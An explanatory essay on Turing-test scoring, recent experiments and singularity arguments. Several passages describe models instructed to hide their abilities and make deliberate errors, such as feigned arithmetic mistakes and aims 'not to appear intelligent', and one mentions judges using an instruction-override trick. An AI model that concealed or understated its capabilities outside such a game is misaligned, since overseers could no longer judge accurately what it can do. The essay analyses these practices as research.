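# Strong AI as a premise of singularity arguments, and what it means to surpass the Turing test by a wide margin

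## Strong AI, the Turing test and the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines that can design better machines begin a series of improvements that takes machine intelligence far beyond human intelligence. Many arguments for it assume that if people can build "strong AI" (artificial intelligence that surpasses the Turing test by a wide margin), a singularity will follow. The phrase "by a wide margin" is informal and has no agreed definition. Writers have defined "strong AI" and "singularity" in several ways, so two people can argue about this assumption without noticing at first that they mean different things by it.

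### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing devised the test as a game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss. Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with that question and wrote that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd.

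In the first version of the game, an interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. They type their replies, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices don't identify them. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. This is close to the version most people now have in mind, in which a judge exchanges text with a hidden human and a hidden machine and must say which is the human.

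Typed conversation prevents looks, voice and strength from affecting the result, while letting the judge raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, an addition problem and a chess endgame.

Turing asked whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well", not whether the computers of 1950 would, so the test was tied from the beginning to a claim about what is possible. He treated a good performance as sufficient to settle the matter, but not necessary. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but do it so differently from a human that it loses the game, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if some machine does play the game well.

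### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The older meaning comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he contrasted weak AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind, with strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other cognitive states. Strong AI in his sense also holds that the program explains how humans understand. Searle defined the position to attack it. In his "Chinese room" thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that his written answers match a native speaker's. He concluded that a system can pass the Turing test without understanding anything.

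The inventor Ray Kurzweil also used the term "strong AI" in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but he meant AI that exceeds human intelligence. Arguments for a singularity depend on this sense, which concerns performance. From here on, "strong AI" means a machine whose performance well exceeds the human level, and "Searle's strong AI" refers to Searle's sense.

Neither sense implies the other. A machine that really understood stories, at the level of a six-year-old, would be strong AI in Searle's sense, though it would outperform hardly anyone. If a machine outdid every engineer while understanding nothing, it would be strong AI only in the performance sense. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses this independence to keep the debate about minds out of the debate about the singularity. He stipulates that, for the purposes of the argument, intelligence is wholly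 a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave. He argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not anyone is right to call them conscious or intelligent.

Not everyone has distinguished the senses of "strong AI". Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the word "singularity", allowed in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) that the singularity might never come if Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose is right. He thought engineers would then be unable to automate design work, and progress in hardware would level off. This makes sense if Penrose is right that no computation can reproduce human thought, but it seems to be a mistake about Searle's view. Searle grants that the man in the room can produce outputs as good as a native speaker's and denies only that he understands them. By the same reasoning,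 Searle could grant that a machine produces excellent chip designs while denying that it knows what a chip is, and engineers would still be able to automate design work.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, writing fifteen years after Turing, supplied the reasoning that leads from very capable machines to a singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives this reasoning in a few sentences, which fall into three steps.

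1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

A machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity must, by definition, surpass everyone at designing machines. Chalmers, who later restated the argument as numbered premises, supplies the further step needed to show that the machine could improve on itself. If humans designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design. Because it is a better designer than any human, it can design a machine better than that, and so one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor,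 provided that each machine actually does what it is capable of.

The third step is less secure than the second. Even if each machine is a little better than the last, progress could be very slow or approach a limit not far above the human level. Good's definition rules out neither possibility.

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it is obedient enough to explain how people can control it. Vinge includes this proviso when he quotes the passage, but Chalmers leaves it out. The proviso concerns whether people could then safely leave the inventing to the machine, not whether an explosion would occur. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but the failure doesn't affect the three steps, because none of them includes a date.

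Turing had come close to this idea. He expected that machines would soon help to write their own programs, and he compared minds to atomic piles. He suggested that in most minds an incoming idea produces, on average, less than one further idea, so the chain of ideas dies out, while in a few minds it grows into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be "super-critical" in this way. But he was writing about ideas within a single mind, and Good added the generations of machines that design other machines.

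### Three uses of "singularity"

Good did not call his intelligence explosion a singularity, and many people who use the word mean something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorted uses of the word into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He attributed a core claim and a stronger claim to each school.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
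|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and forecasters can date the arrival of AI with fair precision | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart can tell what a superhuman mind would do, so nobody can predict that future at all | Vinge |
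| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human can apply their intelligence to making still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong event-horizon claim that no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress would no longer follow the old curve once the designers were faster and smarter than people.

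Self-improvement has a threshold, like the critical size of Turing's pile, at the point where each improvement triggers one more. Suppose each improvement triggers, on average, *r* others of the same size. The total from a single first improvement, counting itself, is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. This gives two improvements if *r* is 0.5 and ten if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and only something outside the process, such as the laws of physics, stops the improvements. Whether intelligence behaves like this is an empirical question.

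Some people take "singularity" to mean that intelligence literally becomes infinite. Chalmers calls this the very strict sense and traces it to a separate argument about speed. Suppose processing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the machines do the work themselves. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now run twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four, so speed would pass every finite bound within four years. Chalmers notes that physics forbids this, and that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. He reserves "singularity" for Good's process.

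The schools also differ in how much they depend on strong AI. The accelerating-change school treats it as one milestone among others on a curve, and bases its argument on the curve. Vinge's event horizon requires minds greater than human, but they need not be machines. He also considered large computer networks that "wake up", close links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human brain. Good's version depends on a machine that can take over the design of machines. Because strong AI is essential to this version, "singularity" will mean an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, which by Chalmers's rough measure is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

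### What the conditional commits anyone to

Given these definitions, the claim is that if strong AI is possible, then there will be a singularity. The premise is that strong AI is possible, or that someone will build it. A person can make this conditional claim without asserting that the premise is true or that there will be a singularity.

The argument for the singularity depends on both the premise and the conditional, and a person can accept either one without the other. A follower of Penrose might agree that machines far better than people at designing machines would set off an explosion, but deny that a computer will ever be such a machine. Vinge was confident about what superhuman machines would lead to, but at times allowed that they might never exist. An engineer might expect machines to outdo people at everything within her lifetime and still deny that an explosion would follow,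 because she expects each gain in intelligence to be harder to find than the last.

Disproving the premise that strong AI is possible would rule out only one route to the singularity. Vinge's other routes, through networks or better brains, would have to be refuted separately. Someone who accepts that a singularity will occur if strong AI is possible, but is certain that none will occur, has to conclude that strong AI is impossible.

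Both sides in the debate take "if strong AI is built, there will be a singularity" to mean that building strong AI would *bring about* a singularity. A sceptic about the premise can still ask whether it would. Neither side means the conditional of elementary logic, which counts as true whenever its if-clause is false, so that anyone who thinks strong AI impossible would have to accept it automatically.

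The sentence also slides from "can" to "will", although machines can't design anything unless someone builds them. Vinge argued that competition closes this gap, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote. Chalmers is more guarded and makes an exception for wars, disasters and deliberate decisions to hold back. Chalmers's wording seems safer, because Vinge's treats a guess about politics as part of the logic.

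### Equality and "far surpass"

Good's definition is stricter than the Turing test. The best a machine can do in the test is be indistinguishable to the judge from the human participant, who may be anyone. Good's machine must far surpass even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities, including machine design, which few human participants could discuss for long.

A machine playing the game also has good reason to hide any superiority it has. Turing answered the objection that a judge could identify the machine by its accuracy in arithmetic by saying that a properly programmed machine would make mistakes on purpose. In his sample dialogue, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine a thousand times better at arithmetic than any human would have to pause and answer in much the same way.

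Turing allowed that machines might surpass people. For any given machine there might be cleverer people, he wrote, "but then again there might be other machines cleverer again, and so on". His test, however, only measures whether a machine has reached the human level. To argue from a human-level machine to Good's ultraintelligent one, someone has to add the claim that the step between them is small, and both Good and Vinge did. Good conceded that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical to build, but thought it fairly probable that the same builders could have an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Vinge saw little doubt that once people can create a machine equal to a human, more intelligent ones will follow shortly. Good's figure was a guess about machines whose design nobody yet knew, and Vinge stated his expectation in a parenthesis, without an argument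 for it.

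## How the Turing test is scored, and what machines have scored

Several research groups report that large language models (LLMs, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) have passed the Turing test, while others report that LLMs fail it. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group scored the test, whom it recruited as judges and how it told the machine to behave. Because of how the test is scored, even the highest possible result could not show that a machine is more capable than people.

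### Two-party and three-party scores

In the two-party form, a judge talks to one hidden partner and says whether it is a human or a machine. The machine's score is the share of its games in which the judge says "human". This score means little unless experimenters also know how often judges recognise real people, because a judge who calls everyone human gives every machine 100 percent. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites an early two-party test in which judges took the best version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for a human in 49.7 percent of games. Judges took the real people for humans in 66 percent of games, so the machine fell well short of them.

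The largest two-party test was an online game called "Human or Not?", in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with either a person or a chatbot. Players identified their partner correctly in 68 percent of all games and in 60 percent of games against a chatbot.

In the three-party form, which is closer to Turing's original game, the judge questions a human and a machine at the same time, knowing that exactly one of them is a machine, and can compare them directly. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) defines the machine's win rate as the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. A win rate of 30 percent therefore means that judges were right 70 percent of the time. At 50 percent, which is parity, judges do no better than guessing. Older language models did much worse in this form than in the two-party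 form, with judges catching them in more than 90 percent of three-party games.

### Turing's criterion and his forecast

Turing set no fixed pass mark. He compared the machine with a man who imitates a woman. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) takes that comparison literally, and so requires experimenters to run the man-woman game as well as the machine's. If men fooled judges in 40 percent of games, a machine would need to fool them in about 40 percent too. Most experimenters leave out the man-woman games and set the pass mark at 50 percent.

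Later in his paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. People often mistake this forecast for the pass mark. On the three-party scale, it corresponds to a machine win rate of at least 30 percent, which is well short of parity. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, Turing said a real pass would take at least 100 years.

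The confusion has led to at least one mistaken announcement. In 2014, the organisers of an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death relied on the forecast to report that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Its developers had modelled it on a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Temtsin and colleagues suspect that this made the judges more tolerant of its poor conversation.

ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, has also come close to the forecast 30 percent. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, one group of judges picked it over a real person in 27 percent of games. Since such a simple program can score nearly 30 percent, that figure can hardly be what Turing meant by playing the game well.

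Researchers similarly disagree about the five minutes. Jones and Bergen treat this as the length Turing suggested for the test, while Temtsin and colleagues and Wellyanto and colleagues treat it as part of his forecast. The second reading fits Turing's paper better, since he mentions no time limit when he describes the game.

### Why a score above parity isn't superhuman

The best possible imitation has a win rate of 50 percent. A higher win rate means that the machine has become easier to tell apart from people.

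OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73 percent in San Diego, so judges were right in only 27 percent of those games. Anyone who knew this could reverse every verdict and be right in 73 percent. In general, if the win rate is *w*, the verdicts are right in a share 1 − *w* of games and the reversed verdicts are right in a share *w*. Someone who knows which to use can identify the machine in the larger of these two shares, which is smallest when *w* is 50 percent. A machine that wins 73 percent of its games is therefore as easy to detect, in principle, as one that wins 27 percent. If a machine won every game, a judge who learned that the partner who seems more human is the machine could identify it every time.

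The judges in San Diego had no chance to learn this, because the experimenters didn't tell them after each round whether they had been right. Jones and Bergen suggest that later experiments could let judges practise with feedback. If the judges learned to reverse their verdicts, the machine's score would drop from 73 percent to about 27 percent, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

Jones and Bergen consider the objection that a score so far from 50 percent means the machine was distinguishable from a person. They answer that judges comparing two real people might also prefer one for her personality or way of writing. This seems right as far as it goes. A student whom judges pick over 73 percent of her classmates is still human, and GPT-4.5 may have behaved like such a student.

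But on Jones and Bergen's account, the extra 23 points measure how well a player fits the judge's idea of a human or clashes with the judge's idea of an AI. A machine can do this better than most people without being better than them at anything else.

Being better than people at skills such as arithmetic can count against a machine, which may have to give slow, wrong answers like the sum in Turing's sample dialogue to pass as human. A judge who gets such an answer can't tell whether the machine is very good at arithmetic or can't add at all.

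Experimenters now write this kind of concealment into the models' instructions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) told the models to play a 19-year-old without "expansive world knowledge", and the software delayed each reply as if someone were typing it. Temtsin and colleagues describe an earlier two-party test in which GPT-4's instructions included the line "You're pretty bad at math".

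The judges' reasons confirm that ignorance helps a player seem human. When judges in San Diego decided that a player was human because it didn't know something, they were right unusually often. One wrote that the player "didn't know something that any AI should know". In UC San Diego's press release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making the mistakes a human would make, not through their knowledge.

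### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen ran their five-minute tests on 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen, and no message could be longer than 300 characters. The 1,023 games they analysed had a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

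The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and they gave it some recent news and facts about the experiment. In the persona prompt, they also told it to play a young, introverted person who was familiar with internet culture and tended to use slang. The baselines were ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that received only the plain prompt.

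| System | Win rate with undergraduates | Win rate with Prolific judges | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69.2% | 75.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 percent. By this rule, a machine could pass just because the judges were guessing, since it would then win about half the time. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Judges in both groups picked the real person over ELIZA far more often than chance would explain, so they were not simply guessing.

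With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50 percent in both groups. Llama's 56 percent combines a score clearly above 50 percent with the Prolific judges and one slightly, but not significantly, below it with the undergraduates. With the plain prompt, both models scored significantly below 50 percent with the undergraduates, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. All four plain-prompt results for the two models are still near or above Turing's 30 percent, so the same data can support the conclusion that the models passed, that they failed, or that they roughly fulfilled Turing's forecast, depending on the standard.

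Many of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, not necessarily because they found it clever. One remarked that an AI wouldn't be so rude.

Few judges tested the kind of ability that Turing had in mind. Judges made small talk about daily life or personal details in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings and experiences in half, but they asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. They argue that in 1950 intelligence may have seemed the main thing machines lacked, so a question about chess looked like a good way to identify a machine. Now that computers excel at chess and arithmetic, judges look for other differences between machines and people.

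### Tests without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues ran the experiment that follows Turing's text most closely, and their machine failed. They recruited 210 people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand for 42 games of each kind, and nobody took part in more than one game. They excluded ten games because of server faults or players who misunderstood their roles, which left 185 people and 37 games of each kind. The judge sat in one room with a laptop for each conversation, the other players sat in another, and the judge could ask questions without a time limit.

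The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model. Judges identified it in 36 of 37 games, giving it a win rate of under 3 percent. When a man imitated a woman, judges were right in only 16 of 37 games, no better than guessing. (One sentence in the paper assigns these figures to the wrong games, but the abstract and the statistical analysis agree on this version.) By Turing's criterion, the machine did far worse than the men, who fooled 21 judges while it fooled one.

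Temtsin and colleagues think that short time limits may explain why other researchers found that machines passed. Their machine games lasted about 14 minutes on average and their man-woman games about 24, and by their count only four of 74 games ended within five minutes. But their analysis found no significant effect of duration on whether the judge was right. This isn't strong evidence that duration makes no difference, because the judges made only one mistake in 37 machine games, which is too few to reveal much of an effect. Still, the experiment can't show that a time limit would have helped the machine pass.

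The choice of model and prompt seems a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was an old model when the paper appeared in August 2026. Its prompt called for formal language, at most two sentences, and frequent grammatical mistakes, an odd combination for a student in a chat. Other tests of models from that generation gave similar results. Temtsin and colleagues review ten seven-minute games in which judges caught ChatGPT-4 nine times. They suggest that their own result may extend to other LLMs, but the later models' scores in San Diego count against this.

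*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a Finnish test with no time limit, in which judges did no better than chance at telling ChatGPT 5.2 from a person. All 36 participants who completed the experiment acted as judges and hidden humans at the same time, typing in Finnish in a web browser. Each judge sent a question to a person and to the model, saw both answers together, made a provisional choice and gave a reason. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right and 16 were wrong, and the experimenters counted three as undecided because the judges had reported the lowest level of confidence.

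Segersven and Henttonen scored the test with an "identification ratio", which is right verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by the total. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is chance. The ratio for the final verdicts was (17 − 16)/36, or about 0.03.

With a sample of 36 and the reported spread, the 95 percent confidence interval around that number runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.36. If half of the undecided verdicts count as right, that range corresponds to judges being right about 35 to 68 percent of the time. The result rules out anything like the 97 percent accuracy in New Zealand, but it doesn't establish parity with much precision. When passing only means that the judges weren't significantly better than chance, a small experiment makes it easy to pass.

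### Duration, prompt, judge and language

Jones and Bergen tested the effect of duration by repeating their experiment with 15-minute games, which the judges couldn't end early. The 205 participants, again from Prolific, completed 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59.3 percent of its games, Llama 55.6 percent and ELIZA 16.8 percent. GPT-5's score was only marginally above parity by the usual statistical standard.

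The change from 73 percent to 59 could come from the ten extra minutes or from the change of model, and Temtsin and colleagues point out that the experiment can't separate the two. Llama gives a cleaner comparison, since the same model with the same persona faced judges from the same website both times. Its win rate fell from 64.7 to 55.6 percent, but with about 150 games in each experiment, a drop of nine points could easily be chance. Within the five-minute study, judges who faced Llama were right more often in longer games, which is another hint that time helps the judge. Longer questioning may bring these models down towards parity, but 15 minutes did not bring them below it.

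The length of a game is also a poor measure of how much questioning takes place. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each judge asked only about five questions on average, partly because everyone also had to answer another player's questions. The 15-minute games in San Diego had a median of 22 messages per conversation, so in that sense the shorter games were a harder test for the machine.

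Prompts had a larger and clearer effect. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36 to 73 percent. Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models, so people had already found out what works before the model scored 73 percent. They argue that this doesn't undermine the result, since every computer program needs instructions of some kind. That is a fair defence of the claim that the machine passed, but a weaker one of the idea that the machine itself knew how to pass, and they concede that the models couldn't easily work out what would seem human without explicit guidance.

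The Finnish test weakens that concession. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and had it write the prompt. The resulting persona was an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. The prompt also includes the aim "not to appear intelligent or helpful" and an instruction not to understand everything too quickly. This is close to Turing's advice about arithmetic, but here the model wrote it. The experimenters' one addition was to tell the model how long each answer should be, based on the length of the human's answer. Human impostors don't get that help, and Segersven and Henttonen say its effect is unclear.

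The choice of judge also changes the score. Undergraduates in San Diego did better than the Prolific judges against every system, possibly because they shared a campus with the hidden humans and could ask about local slang or places to have lunch. They also asked more questions about logic and mathematics. Neither knowing about LLMs nor frequently using chatbots consistently helped. The most successful judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions. Jones and Bergen can't say whether these tactics worked or whether better judges happened to use them.

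A common but false belief about machines can make judges do worse than chance. Formal and spoken Finnish differ markedly, and Segersven and Henttonen expected that a model trained mostly on other languages would struggle with the spoken variety. Many judges assumed the same, and in 23 of the provisional choices they treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right twice and wrong 15 times, with six undecided. This is a more extreme form of the 73 percent effect, and here the cause is visible. The judges noticed a real difference between the two players but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

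That finding bears on Jones and Bergen's argument for their own result. They accept that a model might fail for superficial reasons, such as prose that is too neat, but deny that it could succeed through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. The Finnish verdicts suggest that a superficial feature can help a model considerably if judges rely on it. A missing comma and a slangy verb form were enough for one judge to choose the model over a person who had given more specific advice.

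Language mattered less than expected, but the subject of the conversation can still matter. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model used the slang and got the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A result from five minutes of small talk therefore doesn't show that a machine could pass as a member of every community.

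### Imitating one particular person

All these machines played a made-up stranger. Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder task, the Personal Imitation Game, in which the judge has to pick out a friend. Everyone discusses a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid off-topic personal questions. The judge has up to ten minutes.

The first test used human impostors, in ten groups of three acquaintances. The judge found the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds, so the impostors succeeded in 13, or 43 percent.

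They then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. It drew on 434,085 messages from ten years of his chats, a personality test, a description of his writing style and a short autobiography. For each reply, software retrieved relevant old messages and passed them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. Twenty of his friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years, took part without being told that one of the players was an AI.

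Judges picked the system over a friend pretending to be the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and over the author himself in 7 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat both as only suggestive. In the rounds against the author, the true accuracy of the friends who judged could be anywhere from 43 to 82 percent.

These scores can also be used to make something like Turing's own comparison of how often a machine and a human succeed as impostors. The system fooled judges in 35 percent of its rounds against the author, while the human impostors in the earlier groups did so in 43 percent. The comparison is only rough because the people and conditions differed, but the gap is small compared with the one in New Zealand.

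Judges who knew the man noticed things a stranger would have missed. Some thought the system used his favourite emojis too often, and one friend thought it used one of his catchphrases too early in the conversation. Another expected him to push back when insulted, but the system didn't. But the judges thought they were choosing between two people, so they weren't looking for a machine, and only 6 of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected one.

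### Longer tests and expert judges

In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a much longer test by 2029. Under their published terms, three judges each interview the machine and three humans for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of conversation. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must match or beat that of at least two of the humans.

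Two hours gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer, teach the player something new or notice contradictions in a life story. The ranking also shows how human the real people seemed to the same judges, which the two-party form usually doesn't. The weak point is that there are only three judges. A machine with a 30 percent chance of convincing each judge, independently of the others, would convince at least two of them in about 22 percent of attempts (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³), although the ranking would stop some of these from counting as a pass.

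The bet still appears to be open. The San Diego result can't settle it because those games lasted at most 15 minutes, and Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more to future work.

They also leave open what would happen with judges who are experts in AI or psychology. Using such judges would depart from Turing's intentions, because he specified in the 1952 broadcast that the judges should not be experts on machines, but the results would perhaps be more interesting. Parity with ordinary judges shows only that they can't find a difference between the model's conversation and a person's. If specialists who had studied the model's habits couldn't find one either, there would be much better reason to think that there is none.

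Requiring the machine to have a body also makes the test harder. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest from 1991 to 2019, reserved its gold medal for a "Total Turing Test" that required a robot, on the assumption that a thinking machine needs a body. Temtsin and colleagues report that nobody ever won the medal and that they know of no current technology that could. This version would test sight and movement, which typed conversation leaves out.

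In 2003, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a version that tests expertise instead of small talk. The hidden human is a leading scientist, such as an astrophysicist from the US National Academy of Sciences, and the judge is another from the same field. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague, then has to say which player is the human. Feigenbaum suggested running the test in three fields and counting the challenge as met if the judge in at least one can't reliably tell the human from the machine.

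A pass in the Feigenbaum test would be much stronger evidence of a machine's abilities than a pass in five minutes of chat, since slang and typing errors wouldn't be enough to sustain a discussion of stellar evolution. The machine also has to match a much higher level of human ability. But the best possible result is still a tie with the human expert. A machine that could solve in seconds a problem that takes an astrophysicist a week would have to wait a week to answer, or the judge could easily identify it.

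## What surpassing the test by a wide margin can mean

A machine can at best tie with a human in the Turing test, so the margin in "surpassing the test by a wide margin" has to be defined by another measure. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several. Some compare the machine with particular people, one is based on which of two agents can imitate the other, and one adds up performance over every possible task. These measures often give conflicting results, and a machine far ahead by one can be behind by another.

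### The standard the test sets

Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that the test targets the normal intelligence of most people rather than the exceptional intelligence of a few, and that a machine therefore has to make the mistakes ordinary people make. His example is spelling. People are supposed to spell perfectly but almost never do, so a program that never misspells a word is a poor model of a person. He calls the attempt to build machines that give correct and exceptional answers "artificial smartness" and reserves "artificial intelligence" for Turing's project of modelling the ordinary mind.

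Kabbach concluded that language models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, because nobody wants a product that makes mistakes. The San Diego results went against that forecast but fit Kabbach's reasoning, since GPT-4.5 did far better with the persona prompt. Exceptional people can also fail. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) mention a human player whom judges took for a machine. One judge explained that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

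If the standard is an average person, a machine can surpass it by a wide margin and still be worse than a great many people. For example, a machine that argued as well as a good barrister would be far better at arguing than the average person, but thousands of people can already argue that well. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes a different test for machines that surpass human abilities, but it examines how a powerful agent treats weaker ones, not how far its abilities exceed those of humans.

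### Better than which people?

Chalmers distinguishes three grades of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. Above-human AI is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He sets the human baseline at current standards, so it doesn't rise if people later improve their brains. He also counts people whose thinking relies partly on non-biological components, such as brain implants, as artificial. A person enhanced this way could therefore be the first above-human AI.

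The three grades depend on a single measure of intelligence that applies to both people and machines. Suppose three people take tests in mathematics, law and biology, each marked out of 10. Each person scores 9 in her own subject and 6 in the other two, for a total of 21. A machine that scores 8 in all three subjects totals 24. By total score it is more intelligent than any of them, but in every subject one of them scores higher. If the measure were the highest single score instead of the total, the machine would come last.

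Chalmers makes this assumption openly. He notes that some people deny that any one property should be called "intelligence", and that abilities that go together in humans might not go together in machines. A single score for intelligence therefore seems less informative for machines than for people. Someone who is excellent at mathematics can nearly always hold a conversation, but a machine might be able to do only one of these.

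Good's definition doesn't require combining scores, because his ultraintelligent machine must far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. The machine with three 8s fails in all three subjects. But under this standard a single weakness disqualifies a machine, even a weakness unrelated to designing machines. For example, a system that revolutionised physics and engineering would not be ultraintelligent if some poets still wrote better sonnets than it did.

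### One-way imitation

Under another definition of superiority, one agent surpasses another if it can imitate the other but the other can't imitate it. For example, a chess master can play like a beginner, but not vice versa. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines this exactly for any two agents that can exchange messages.

To find out whether agent A can imitate agent B, an experimenter makes one copy of B the judge. The judge talks to a hidden partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is A, with instructions to imitate B. The judge then says whether the partner is a B. Let *p*(A, B) be the probability that the judge is right, and let *ε* be a small tolerance. Then:

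- A matches B, written A ≥ B, if *p*(A, B) ≤ ½ + *ε*.
- A surpasses B, written A > B, if A ≥ B is true and B ≥ A is false.

If A is a machine and B is a human, the condition A ≥ B is close to a two-party Turing test. In the reverse condition, B ≥ A, the machine is the judge and the human must pass as a copy of it.

This definition can count abilities that a machine has to hide in the ordinary test. A machine could feign bad arithmetic while imitating a person, then use its real arithmetic to catch people who imitate it. But the definition sets a low bar for superiority. A machine that had reached parity and could also multiply ten-digit numbers instantly would surpass people, even if it did nothing else better.

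The definition also can't measure how wide the margin is, because a judge can't be right more than 100 percent of the time. If the judge always catches the person, the result is the same whether the judge used multiplication or physics that no human understands.

Imitation also takes knowledge of the target, as well as ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues imagine an agent B that asks its partner for a password stored in every copy of B. No other agent can pass, however capable it is. They therefore define a variant in which the imitator, A, may question a specimen of B before the game starts, and so can ask for the password. A can't consult the specimen during the game, because it could then relay the judge's questions and copy the answers.

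This relation can rank agents only if it is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Transitivity can fail even though A can imitate B and B can imitate C, because A has only shown that it can satisfy B as a judge, and C may ask different questions.

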